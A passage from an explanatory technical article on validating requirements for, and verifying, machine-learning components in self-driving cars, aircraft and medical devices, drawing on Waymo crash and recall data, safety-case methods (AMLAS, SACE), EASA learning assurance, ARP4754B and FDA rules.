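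A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, and engineers may want to know its death rate rather than only an upper limit. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, requires data on (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people had died.

The longest distance is for showing that the cars are better than people. Let *λ*₀ be the human death rate and *λ*₁ the lower rate of the cars. The required distance is

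*n* = *λ*₁((1.645 + 0.842)/(*λ*₀ − *λ*₁))²

where 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5 percent, and 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of recognising cars that really are safer. For cars 20 percent safer than human drivers, the answer is about 11 billion miles. For cars only 5 percent safer, it is 215 billion, because the difference between the two rates appears squared in the denominator.

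Less serious events are more common and need fewer miles:

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

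Kalra and Paddock consider these distances optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as fixed and known. Many crashes go unreported, and the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the cars' death rate stays constant, but developers change the software during the test, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

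"Driving to Safety" concluded that developers cannot show that a car is safe through test driving alone and need other evidence, including simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. Even with that evidence, it might be impossible to establish a car's safety before releasing it, so the report recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence accumulates.

### Crash data from 271 million driverless miles

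When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's fleet of 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 200 times as far. Waymo says its taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, the 275 million miles in the simplest RAND case would take 16 months instead of 12.5 years, but the 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

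Waymo compares its crashes in five US cities with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These differences are already clear because they are much larger than the 20 percent in the RAND example. The published figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, while the benchmark predicts about 58. The exact 95 percent interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is between about 85 and 99 percent.

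The results for a single city are less informative. In Atlanta, the cars had no crashes with a serious injury or death in 8.6 million miles, which appears as a 100 percent reduction. Cars crashing at the human rate would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance on average, and would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

They also do not answer the question about deaths, because this comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in the 271.3 million miles, the 95 percent upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Their number is a national figure that includes freeways, motorcycles and heavy trucks, so it is not a fair comparison for city taxis.

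The comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark, which Waymo derives from police records, excluding freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo also assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82, so the correction cannot explain most of the difference. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are. But it counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report, so some recent cases may be missing.

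Waymo selects the method and has an obvious interest in the results it publishes. But it bases the crash counts on reports that federal rules require, and it lists the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Waymo was less careful in its September 2026 announcement, where it wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, although 841 is an estimate of injury crashes avoided and has a margin of error.

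The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 at the benchmark rate. They had 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169. A car that braked for phantom stop signs would probably have more rear-end crashes, but these totals do not show which vehicle was in front or why it slowed down.

Even a very good crash record does not confirm that a detector meets its allocated requirement. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Such a map can include stop signs, and if a car stops because of its map, the stop is not evidence that its camera detected the sign. The record is evidence about the complete vehicle on those roads, with all its safeguards working together.

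The crash data also arrives only after release. Waymo calls it a retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case to decide whether its system is ready for the road. The company also needs separate evidence when it puts its system into another car, because data from millions of miles in an older vehicle cannot show whether the new one's cameras point in the right direction or how quickly it stops. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it had begun driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 autonomously with a specialist on board, to validate the technology before removing the specialist.

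## What happens when a result falls short

When an AI system misses a limit in one of these tests, its developers cannot decide alone that the shortfall is acceptable, because they do not know everything the rest of the car relies on. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to tell the engineers responsible for the encompassing system when the AI system does not fully meet its requirements or meets them only in part of its input space. They also report the conditions that trigger each known weakness, so that other teams can add safeguards. A measurable condition, such as a haze level above 0.5, is more useful to those teams than a general statement that the detector is weaker in fog.

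### Four responses to a shortfall

The stop-sign detector has this weakness. It meets its mAP requirement only up to a haze level of 0.5. In the fog assumed earlier, signs more than 46 metres away exceed that level, but the allocated requirement covers signs up to 80 metres away.

The developers can retrain the model with more images of fog, or change the network. Neither requires changes to the rest of the car, but a model that improves in fog may get worse in clear air, so the testers have to repeat the whole verification, not only the fog tests.

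The vehicle engineers can add a monitor or a second source of information, such as a map of stop signs. Suppose the detector misses 2 percent of signs in fog and the map omits 5 percent. If the two failures are independent, the car misses 0.1 percent, which is within the hypothetical limit of 0.2 percent. But if the signs the detector misses are temporary ones at roadworks, which no map contains, the car still misses 2 percent. A monitor can also introduce failures. SMIRK's safety cage fixed its false detections but made it miss far more pedestrians at close range.

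They can also narrow the ODD. Hawkins gives the example of renegotiating the allocated requirement so that the system has to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Waymo did something similar for flooded roads. Its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps (NHTSA, 2026). A restriction like this needs its own requirement, because a person or system has to detect the fog or flood in time.

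The remaining option is to change the requirement. If the car slows to 50 kilometres per hour in such fog, it needs about 32 metres to brake gently and travels another 14 metres during one second of video, so detecting the sign at 46 metres is enough. The engineers can then lower the required detection distance from 80 metres to 46 for foggy conditions, provided that the car does slow down.

### Learning from a result and fitting the requirement to it

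The new distance follows from the car's speed and brakes, so it would be right for any detector. If a team could defend its new requirement to someone who had not seen the results, it has probably learned something rather than just changed the requirement to fit them.

Suppose a test vehicle passes roadworks where a worker holds a stop sign on a pole. The detector finds the sign, but the tracker is designed for signs that stay in one place, so it discards this one when the worker walks. Nobody had listed hand-held signs as a hazard, so the team adds a requirement for them. The system fails this requirement, but the requirement would have been needed even if the tracker had kept the sign.

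Now suppose the detector misses 6 of 1,497 signs. The upper 95 percent limit on its miss rate is 0.79 percent, which is above the required 0.2 percent, so the detector fails. The team then raises the permitted rate to 0.8 percent and records a pass. The road and the car haven't changed, but the requirement now allows the car to miss four signs per 1,000 miles instead of one on the invented route with 500 signs. The test is also no longer useful, because a team can always pass if it sets the limit after seeing the result.

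Relaxing a requirement after a failed test is sometimes legitimate. Detector B failed the mAP requirement but met the allocated limits on missed signs and false detections, so replacing the mAP requirement with those limits would be a correction.

Because both kinds of change can follow the same bad result, the team needs safeguards that tell them apart:

- It writes a fresh justification that starts from the harm to be prevented. "The car now brakes from a lower speed" is a reason, while "the model achieves 0.8 percent" is not.
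- It keeps the old requirement, the result that prompted the change and the links to the safety goal. A reader who finds a 1 percent limit in SMIRK's requirements and a 3 percent limit in its results needs such a record to know what happened in between.
- It collects new verification data, because the developers will use the recordings that exposed the hand-held sign to fix the tracker.
- Someone who does not answer for the release date reviews the change. If it affects the allocated requirement, the vehicle engineers have to agree too, since the calculation of how many signs the car may miss is theirs.

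### Keeping the two claims apart in a safety argument

A safety argument helps here if it separates the claim that a requirement is right from the claim that the system meets it. AMLAS, the guidance on machine-learning components, gives each claim its own part of the argument. One part has to use the requirements validation results to show that the refined requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, and another has to use the verification results to show that the model satisfies the refined requirements. Hawkins builds the stop-sign argument the same way, with separate fragments for the allocated requirements, the refined requirements, the data, the model and its verification.

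A team that lowers a threshold then has to justify the new one. If the detector scores 0.87 and the team changes the requirement from 0.90 to 0.85, the verification fragment is sound again, but the fragment about the refined requirement now needs a reason why 0.85 is enough. An argument with the single claim "the detector is good enough" would not have shown this change.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies the separation to the whole vehicle or robot and leaves the trained components to AMLAS. The top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. SACE divides this into a claim about operation within the defined context and one about operation outside it, for example if fog thickens during a journey. For operation within the context, engineers identify the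 hazardous scenarios, then write a safe operating concept, which specifies behaviour that would prevent or limit the harm.

The argument then moves down through the levels of the design. At each level, engineers claim that the design addresses every safety requirement, and support this with evidence at that level, claims about the level below, or both. SACE has one stage for defining and validating the requirements and another for verifying the system, each with its own argument pattern. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage.

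Doubts about the evidence have a place of their own. In the diagrams, a black square called an assurance claim point marks an item that needs a further argument for trusting it. The list of hazardous scenarios carries one, because an argument that the system handles every listed scenario is worth little if the list is short. For the stop-sign detector, the engineers might record these doubts:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | What would help to resolve it |
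|---|---|---|---|
| An mAP of 0.90 is enough to satisfy the allocated requirements | Expert review | Detector A reaches 0.90 but misses the sign in 10 percent of frames | Separate limits on missed signs and false detections |
| The model reaches 0.90 in fog | Tests up to a haze level of 0.5 | The team altered photographs to imitate fog, and nobody defined "high" fog | Photographs taken in real fog, and a fog density in the ODD |
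| The installed system detects enough signs | A test drive on which the car stopped at every sign | The car may have stopped because of its map | Logs of what the camera system reported |

The first doubt is about whether the requirement is right, and more testing of the model would not remove it. Better tests might remove the other two, which are about whether the system meets the requirement.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

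SACE uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, criticized this approach in a 2011 paper on safety cases. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook the rest, so engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

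The standard example is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for decades.

Haddon-Cave wanted the military to keep using safety cases, but to make them shorter and understandable to the people who operate the aircraft. He proposed renaming them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on assurance methods, later proposed that authors search for *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false, and keep them in the argument along with the answers. Defenders of safety cases point out that engineers are biased whether or not they write an argument, and that a written argument at least gives a sceptic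 something to attack.

That last reply is persuasive only if a sceptic reads the argument, because an author can fill in a box marked "doubts" with harmless ones. It would probably do more good to give an outsider a day to design a bad detector that passes the requirement, like the one that always outputs "nobody". The outsider would also need the authority to delay the release if they succeed.

### Checks after release

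SACE's top claim covers the system's whole life, but SACE's activities end before deployment, so other work has to keep the claim true after that. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for requirements that support safety during operation, and for a process that updates the data when the deployed system reveals a weakness.

Field monitoring, like road testing, needs an independent record of what the system missed, such as a map, a human review of selected video, or reports from outside the company. Engineers should decide in advance what result will make them act. If a fleet passes 100,000 stop signs a week, a miss rate of 0.2 percent means about 200 misses. If misses are independent, the weekly count would typically vary by about 14 either way, so 250 misses would be a clear warning. If 60 of those 250 came from one sign behind a tree, the engineers would have a local problem that is easier to fix.

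A good score also goes out of date, for example when a town introduces a new kind of sign or the company starts a service in a snowier city. Engineers then have to re-evaluate the model on current data and reconsider the requirement, because the number of signs per mile and the braking distance may have changed.

Retraining requires more checks because it can change every weight in the network, and the old test results are for a model that is no longer in the car. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 2 of the same 1,500 signs. Their scores are identical, but if the new version misses two signs beside a school that the old one found, the update has made the car worse in a place where missing a sign is especially dangerous. Testers therefore compare the individual failures as well as the totals, verify the new version on data its developers have not seen, and repeat the tests in the vehicle.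 The vehicle tests are needed even if the updated component has improved by its own measure, because other components may have depended on its old behaviour.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

A change of this kind led to a recall in December 2025. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign on the side of the bus. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

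In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses provided the independent record that field monitoring needs. In November, Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, told Waymo it had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. One car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school, which would have narrowed the ODD by time of day. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo would do so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused the district's request, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

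Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was waiting for a stopped bus, the software could determine that the car was in the way and make it drive on. The features already existed, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the car predicts other road users' intentions. Waymo does not specify whether the change involved retraining a model.

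Waymo found its first known case, also on 22 September, through its own field monitoring. Engineers identified the cause in October, and after what the company calls "successful validation" it installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 related citations.

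#### Missing, wrong or unmet

On this account, the software was pursuing two aims that are each sensible, and they came into conflict. Three explanations fit:

| Explanation | What would have happened | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement was missing | Nobody had specified which aim takes priority at a stopped school bus | No such rule in the requirements before August 2025 |
| The requirement was wrong | A rule told the car to clear the way for priority vehicles, with no exception for a bus that is loading | The text of that rule |
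| The requirement was unmet | A rule told the car to stay put, and the August release broke it | The rule, and a test that missed the fault or that nobody ran |

Neither the timing nor the remedy shows which explanation is correct. The behaviour began with the August release, which seems to favour the last explanation, since the earlier software had apparently behaved correctly. But a gap in the requirements could have existed for years without effect until the new prediction method exposed it, if the old method seldom identified the car as being in the way. The remedy is consistent with all three explanations, because Waymo would have had to change the same priority in each case.

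The state traffic laws show that the car's behaviour was wrong, but not how Waymo had translated the law into requirements on its software. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the recall, NHTSA asked for much of the information needed to settle the question, including when a Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus, how the company assesses whether its software obeys the signals on buses, and what tests and design changes it had made. The requirements in force on 20 August, with the test results for that release, would probably be enough to choose between the explanations.

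Whichever one is correct, Waymo's checks on the August release did not stop the fault from reaching the public. A prediction component can become more accurate on average and still cause problems in the planner, and only a test with a stationary school bus and a car that seems to block it would have shown this. Waymo later reported a comparable conflict on freeways, where its cars could drive at speed into construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

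#### Incidents after the fix

The Austin district counted five violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that it had updated its software. These are weak evidence against the fix because some cars did not receive the new software until 17 November. The latest violation the district had recorded by 20 November took place on the 14th, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

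Later incidents are harder to dismiss. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The findings do not mention the conflict described in the recall. The immediate fault was a person's wrong answer, which raises the question of whether the requirements should allow one such answer to let the car proceed while the stop arm is out.

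There may also have been a perception problem. Waymo said the lights and stop sign had not been visible to its car in the Atlanta incident. In February 2026 its safety chief told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the Austin district to collect data on different lighting patterns (Medill on the Hill, 2026). Better data would help if the model misreads the lights, but not if it reads them correctly and its output is then overridden. Waymo's hotfix could therefore have passed a sound validation against the fault its engineers had found and still left the cars driving past buses for other reasons.

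In November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas almost a year has passed since the fix, and Waymo's weekly mileage has roughly doubled. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the fix and 20 in the 30 school weeks after it, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by a third. If the cars also drove twice as far each week, the rate per mile would have fallen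 by two-thirds. The real rates are not public because NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in Waymo's first known case.

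Even complete figures would not settle whether to judge Waymo's cars against human drivers or against the law. In January 2026, Waymo's safety chief said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped buses each group encountered, which NHTSA requested for Waymo. But the law requires every driver to stop, and a car that passes fewer stopped buses than people do can still break it. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues warn that the tolerable risk for an autonomous system may differ from that for an equivalent conventional one, so comparing them directly may be a poor way to judge whether the autonomous system is safe enough.

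## How aviation and medical-device rules separate the two checks

Waymo's cars had already passed stopped school buses in traffic when NHTSA asked the company how its software decides when to do so. In aviation, a manufacturer has to justify the requirements for a system's behavior to the authority before anyone flies with it. US medical-device makers also have to check a device's requirements before selling it, but they use "validation" mainly for a later check on the finished device.

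### Validation in ARP4754B

ARP4754B is the main guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems. SAE International, a US-based standards organisation, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which numbers it ED-79B. The guideline defines validation as checking that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as checking that the implementation meets them.

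In aviation, validation means requirements validation. If aviation engineers tested whether a finished aircraft met its stopping-distance requirement, they would call the test verification.

A requirement is correct if it is necessary, unambiguous, verifiable and consistent with the others. A set of requirements is complete if a system that met them all would satisfy everyone with a stake in it, including passengers, crews, maintenance staff and authorities. Engineers can show correctness and completeness by tracing each requirement to the one above it, by analysis, modelling or tests, by comparison with a similar system in service, or by review. They also have to validate their assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot will react to a warning. Ideally, they finish this work before anyone builds the system.

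The effort depends on the development assurance level, which runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. At levels A and B, someone other than the author of a requirement must take part in validating it. In June 2026, SAE International issued its *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* with further advice on points in the guideline that are hard to put into practice.

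Once engineers have validated the system requirements, other standards govern the software and hardware. These standards assume that people wrote the design and can trace the source code to the requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that this assumption fails for a trained model, because nobody can trace its weights to a functional need.

### EASA's learning assurance process

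The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a process called learning assurance to fill this gap. It grew out of a 2020 project in which EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural networks for aircraft, extended the V-model into a W. In the first V, a team prepares data, trains a model and verifies it on the developers' computers. In the second, the team converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again.

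In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA distinguishes several checks:

| Step in the process | What the applicant checks | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements validation | The requirements on the machine-learning part, its ODD, its data and its architecture | Requirements validation |
| Data verification | The data, against the data requirements | Dataset verification |
| Learning process validation | Candidate models, on the validation data | Validation in the machine-learning sense |
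| Learning process verification | The trained model, on test data and against its requirements | Verification |
| Inference model verification | The converted model, first by itself and then with the sensors and other parts | Verification |
| Verification of the requirements | The machine-learning part, fully integrated in the overall system | Verification |

Both senses of "validation" appear in the same process, a few steps apart. The check in the first row happens before any training and relies mostly on ARP4754B for its method. Experts on the surrounding system and on machine learning have to review whether the ODD includes the right parameters, ranges, and dependencies between parameters. For example, thick cloud might limit the altitudes at which a camera is useful.

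After the team has trained and verified the model, EASA asks the applicant to reassess the ODD and confirm that it was appropriate. The concept paper calls this step data verification, but it is partly requirements validation. Repeating that validation makes sense because developers often learn which conditions matter only when they see where a model fails.

The process also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform in service than it did in development. One classical bound depends on the model's VC dimension *d*, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model can fit. With *n* training examples and a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the gap between the two error rates is less than

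√((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*))/*n*)

A VC dimension of one million is modest for a neural network. With that dimension and ten million training images, the bound allows a gap of about 55 percentage points, which is useless for a safety requirement. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would require roughly 124 billion images.

EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large and points to another kind, which uses separate test data and does not depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on *n* independent test images by at most √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)). Limiting this gap to one percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 15,000 images. Like the stop-sign tests, this method requires independent images from the conditions in which the system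 will work.

In its concept paper, EASA expects an applicant who moves an approved function to another airport to review the boundaries of the ODD, but not to validate the requirements again. This part of the process is harder to defend, because the ODD is one of the things the applicant originally had to validate. If the new airport has a sloping or unusually short runway, someone should check whether the old requirement is still enough.

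### A landing aid, from requirement to check

EASA applies the process to a landing aid that Daedalean developed for small aircraft. The aid works on hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. The system finds the runway in the camera image and crops the image to the area around it. A neural network then determines the runway's shape in the cropped image, and conventional software uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

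EASA acknowledges that the project did not write down and validate a complete set of requirements, and says that doing so would be a central part of a real assessment. An invented requirement shows what this step would involve.

Suppose that, at 1,500 metres from a runway 1,000 metres long, the system must estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline to within 5 metres. If the aircraft is *y* metres to one side, the near end of the runway appears *y*/1,500 radians away from the direction in which the runway points, and the far end *y*/2,500 radians. Let Δ*θ* be the difference between these two angles. Then

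*y* = Δ*θ* × 1,500 × 2,500/1,000 = 3,750Δ*θ*

If the camera spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels, one pixel covers about 0.00026 radians, so a one-pixel error in this difference shifts the estimate by about 1 metre. The refined requirement is that the network must estimate the horizontal offset between the two ends of the runway in the image to within 5 pixels.

Validating this requirement before training would reveal two problems. The first is that the metric can miss errors in the position of the runway's corners. To evaluate the box drawn around the runway, EASA suggests the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the intersection over union. From 1,500 metres, a runway 30 metres wide spans about 76 pixels at its near end but only 46 at its far end. If the aircraft is close to the centreline, the network could place the far end 10 pixels too far to one side without changing the box. The Jaccard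 distance would still be 0, but the position estimate would be wrong by about 10 metres. The metric is suitable for finding the runway, but guiding the aircraft needs a separate requirement on the corners.

The permitted error also depends on the runway's length. For a 600-metre runway, the factor in the formula rises from 3,750 to 5,250, and the permitted error falls from 5 pixels to 3.6. EASA lists the main parameters for this system as altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. Runway length is not among them, so a model could meet a 5-pixel requirement throughout the listed conditions and still guide the pilot badly towards a short runway.

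The data requirements follow from the refined requirement. Annotators mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and their errors must be well below 5 pixels. Daedalean's procedure includes a manual review of the labels and a statistical analysis. A separate group creates the test data, which the developers cannot access and which must include runways that are not in the training data. The number of runways matters more than the number of images. By the formula for tests without failures, a network that made no serious error on 20 new runways would rule out only a failure rate above 14 percent of runways.

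The team then measures the errors on the test data, first with the trained model and then with the version converted for the aircraft. In flight, the team can compare the system's output with GPS and with the radio signals of an instrument landing system, as the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2022 evaluation did. Ordinary GPS can be wrong by several metres, so checking a 5-metre requirement would need a more accurate reference.

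### Aviation's rules in late 2026

The landing aid can contribute to failures that EASA classes as hazardous, one step below catastrophic. On a large aircraft, such a failure would normally require level B, although small aircraft and designs with independent backups may qualify for a lower level. The first issue of the planned industry standard for machine learning (SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324) goes no higher than level C, so it would not cover a landing aid that needs level B.

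SAE International and EUROCAE described the seventh draft of the standard in August 2025. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. It excludes human factors and information security, and leaves other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to a second issue. The standard treats the model and its data processing as one "machine learning constituent". Requirements for this constituent come from the usual system process, so ARP4754B still applies at the levels above it.

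According to the committee's presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That can be true only if the thresholds are right, and the 5-pixel threshold was wrong for a short runway.

The standard, ED-324, is late. EUROCAE's target was 31 December 2025, according to an older copy of the working group's page. By August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026, with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot still to process. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's page as of October 2026, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. A separate document of worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

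EASA's own rules are not final either. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, whose detailed specifications for trustworthy AI respond to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

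EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The new version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). The concept paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for an individual project. An applicant in late 2026 therefore has to agree much of the method with EASA case by case.

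### Design verification and design validation in US device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that analyses medical images. For almost 30 years, its quality system regulation required manufacturers to carry out design verification and design validation. Verification had to confirm that the design output met the written requirements, called the design input. Validation had to ensure that the device met users' needs and its intended uses, and had to include tests of production units, or their equivalents, in actual or simulated use.

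Software might flag chest X-rays that show signs of pneumonia so that a radiologist reads them first. If one requirement is that it must find 90 percent of pneumonia cases, testing it on labelled X-rays would be design verification. Design validation would include having radiologists use the finished software to see whether X-rays of patients with pneumonia are read sooner. The software could pass verification and fail validation if it flagged so many healthy patients that radiologists began to ignore it.

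The old regulation also covered requirements validation, but did not use that name. Manufacturers had to ensure that design inputs were appropriate for the intended use, including the needs of the patient, and have a way to deal with incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting requirements. A designated person had to review and approve the inputs. The regulation defined design validation as establishing that the device's *specifications* conform with user needs and intended uses, although the detailed rule required tests of the device itself.

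The Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. It replaced most of the old text, including the section on design controls, with a reference to ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management in medical devices. The standard keeps the two checks in separate clauses, so manufacturers still verify design outputs against design inputs and validate representative products for their intended use before releasing them.

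The wording is now stricter. Requirements must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate. Verification and validation plans must also state the acceptance criteria and, where appropriate, the statistical techniques and the reason for the sample size, which the old section on design controls did not mention. A manufacturer that plans to test its software on 200 pneumonia cases should therefore be able to explain why 200 is enough. The design rules apply to any device automated with software, even in the lowest risk class.

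In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA notes that the AI community often uses "validation" for curating data and tuning a model, activities that can form part of training. The FDA treats tuning as part of development and uses "validation" only for confirming, with objective evidence, that a device can consistently fulfil the requirements for a specific intended use.

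The difference matters when a company tells the FDA that it "validated" its software on 5,000 X-rays. If the developers used those X-rays to choose the best of 20 models, the score is probably too high, like the pedestrian detector's 91.8 percent.

### X-rays from another hospital

Medical researchers use "external validation" for a further check, in which they test a finished model on data from a hospital that supplied none of the development data. This counts as verification only if someone set a threshold beforehand, but the results can be informative even without one.

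In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues studied about 158,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

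A network trained on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places. On the Indiana X-rays, the AUC fell to 0.815. The 95 percent interval for Indiana is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, because only about 1 percent of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, but even the upper end is below 0.931. In three of the five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, the models did significantly worse at the unfamiliar one.

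The likely reason is that the network had learned to recognise hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of those from the NIH, so an X-ray's source was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. In a separate test, a network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from each source. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.861.

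Randomly splitting the data into training, validation and test sets could not have exposed this, because the clue works equally well in all three. A reviewer could have found the risk earlier by asking whether the data requirements allowed the disease to be much more common at one hospital than at another. This is a question for dataset validation, and answering it does not require a model.

A requirement can also become wrong at a new hospital even if the model performs as before. Suppose the software marks 90 percent of X-rays that show pneumonia and correctly leaves 90 percent of the others unmarked. At a hospital where 34.2 percent of X-rays show pneumonia, about 82 percent of the marked X-rays are real cases. Where only 1.2 percent show it, about 10 percent are, or roughly nine false alarms for every real case. The manufacturer has to decide whether the software is still useful there,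 just as engineers have to recalculate the permitted miss rate for stop signs when a car moves to a town with more of them.

### Accuracy and patient benefit

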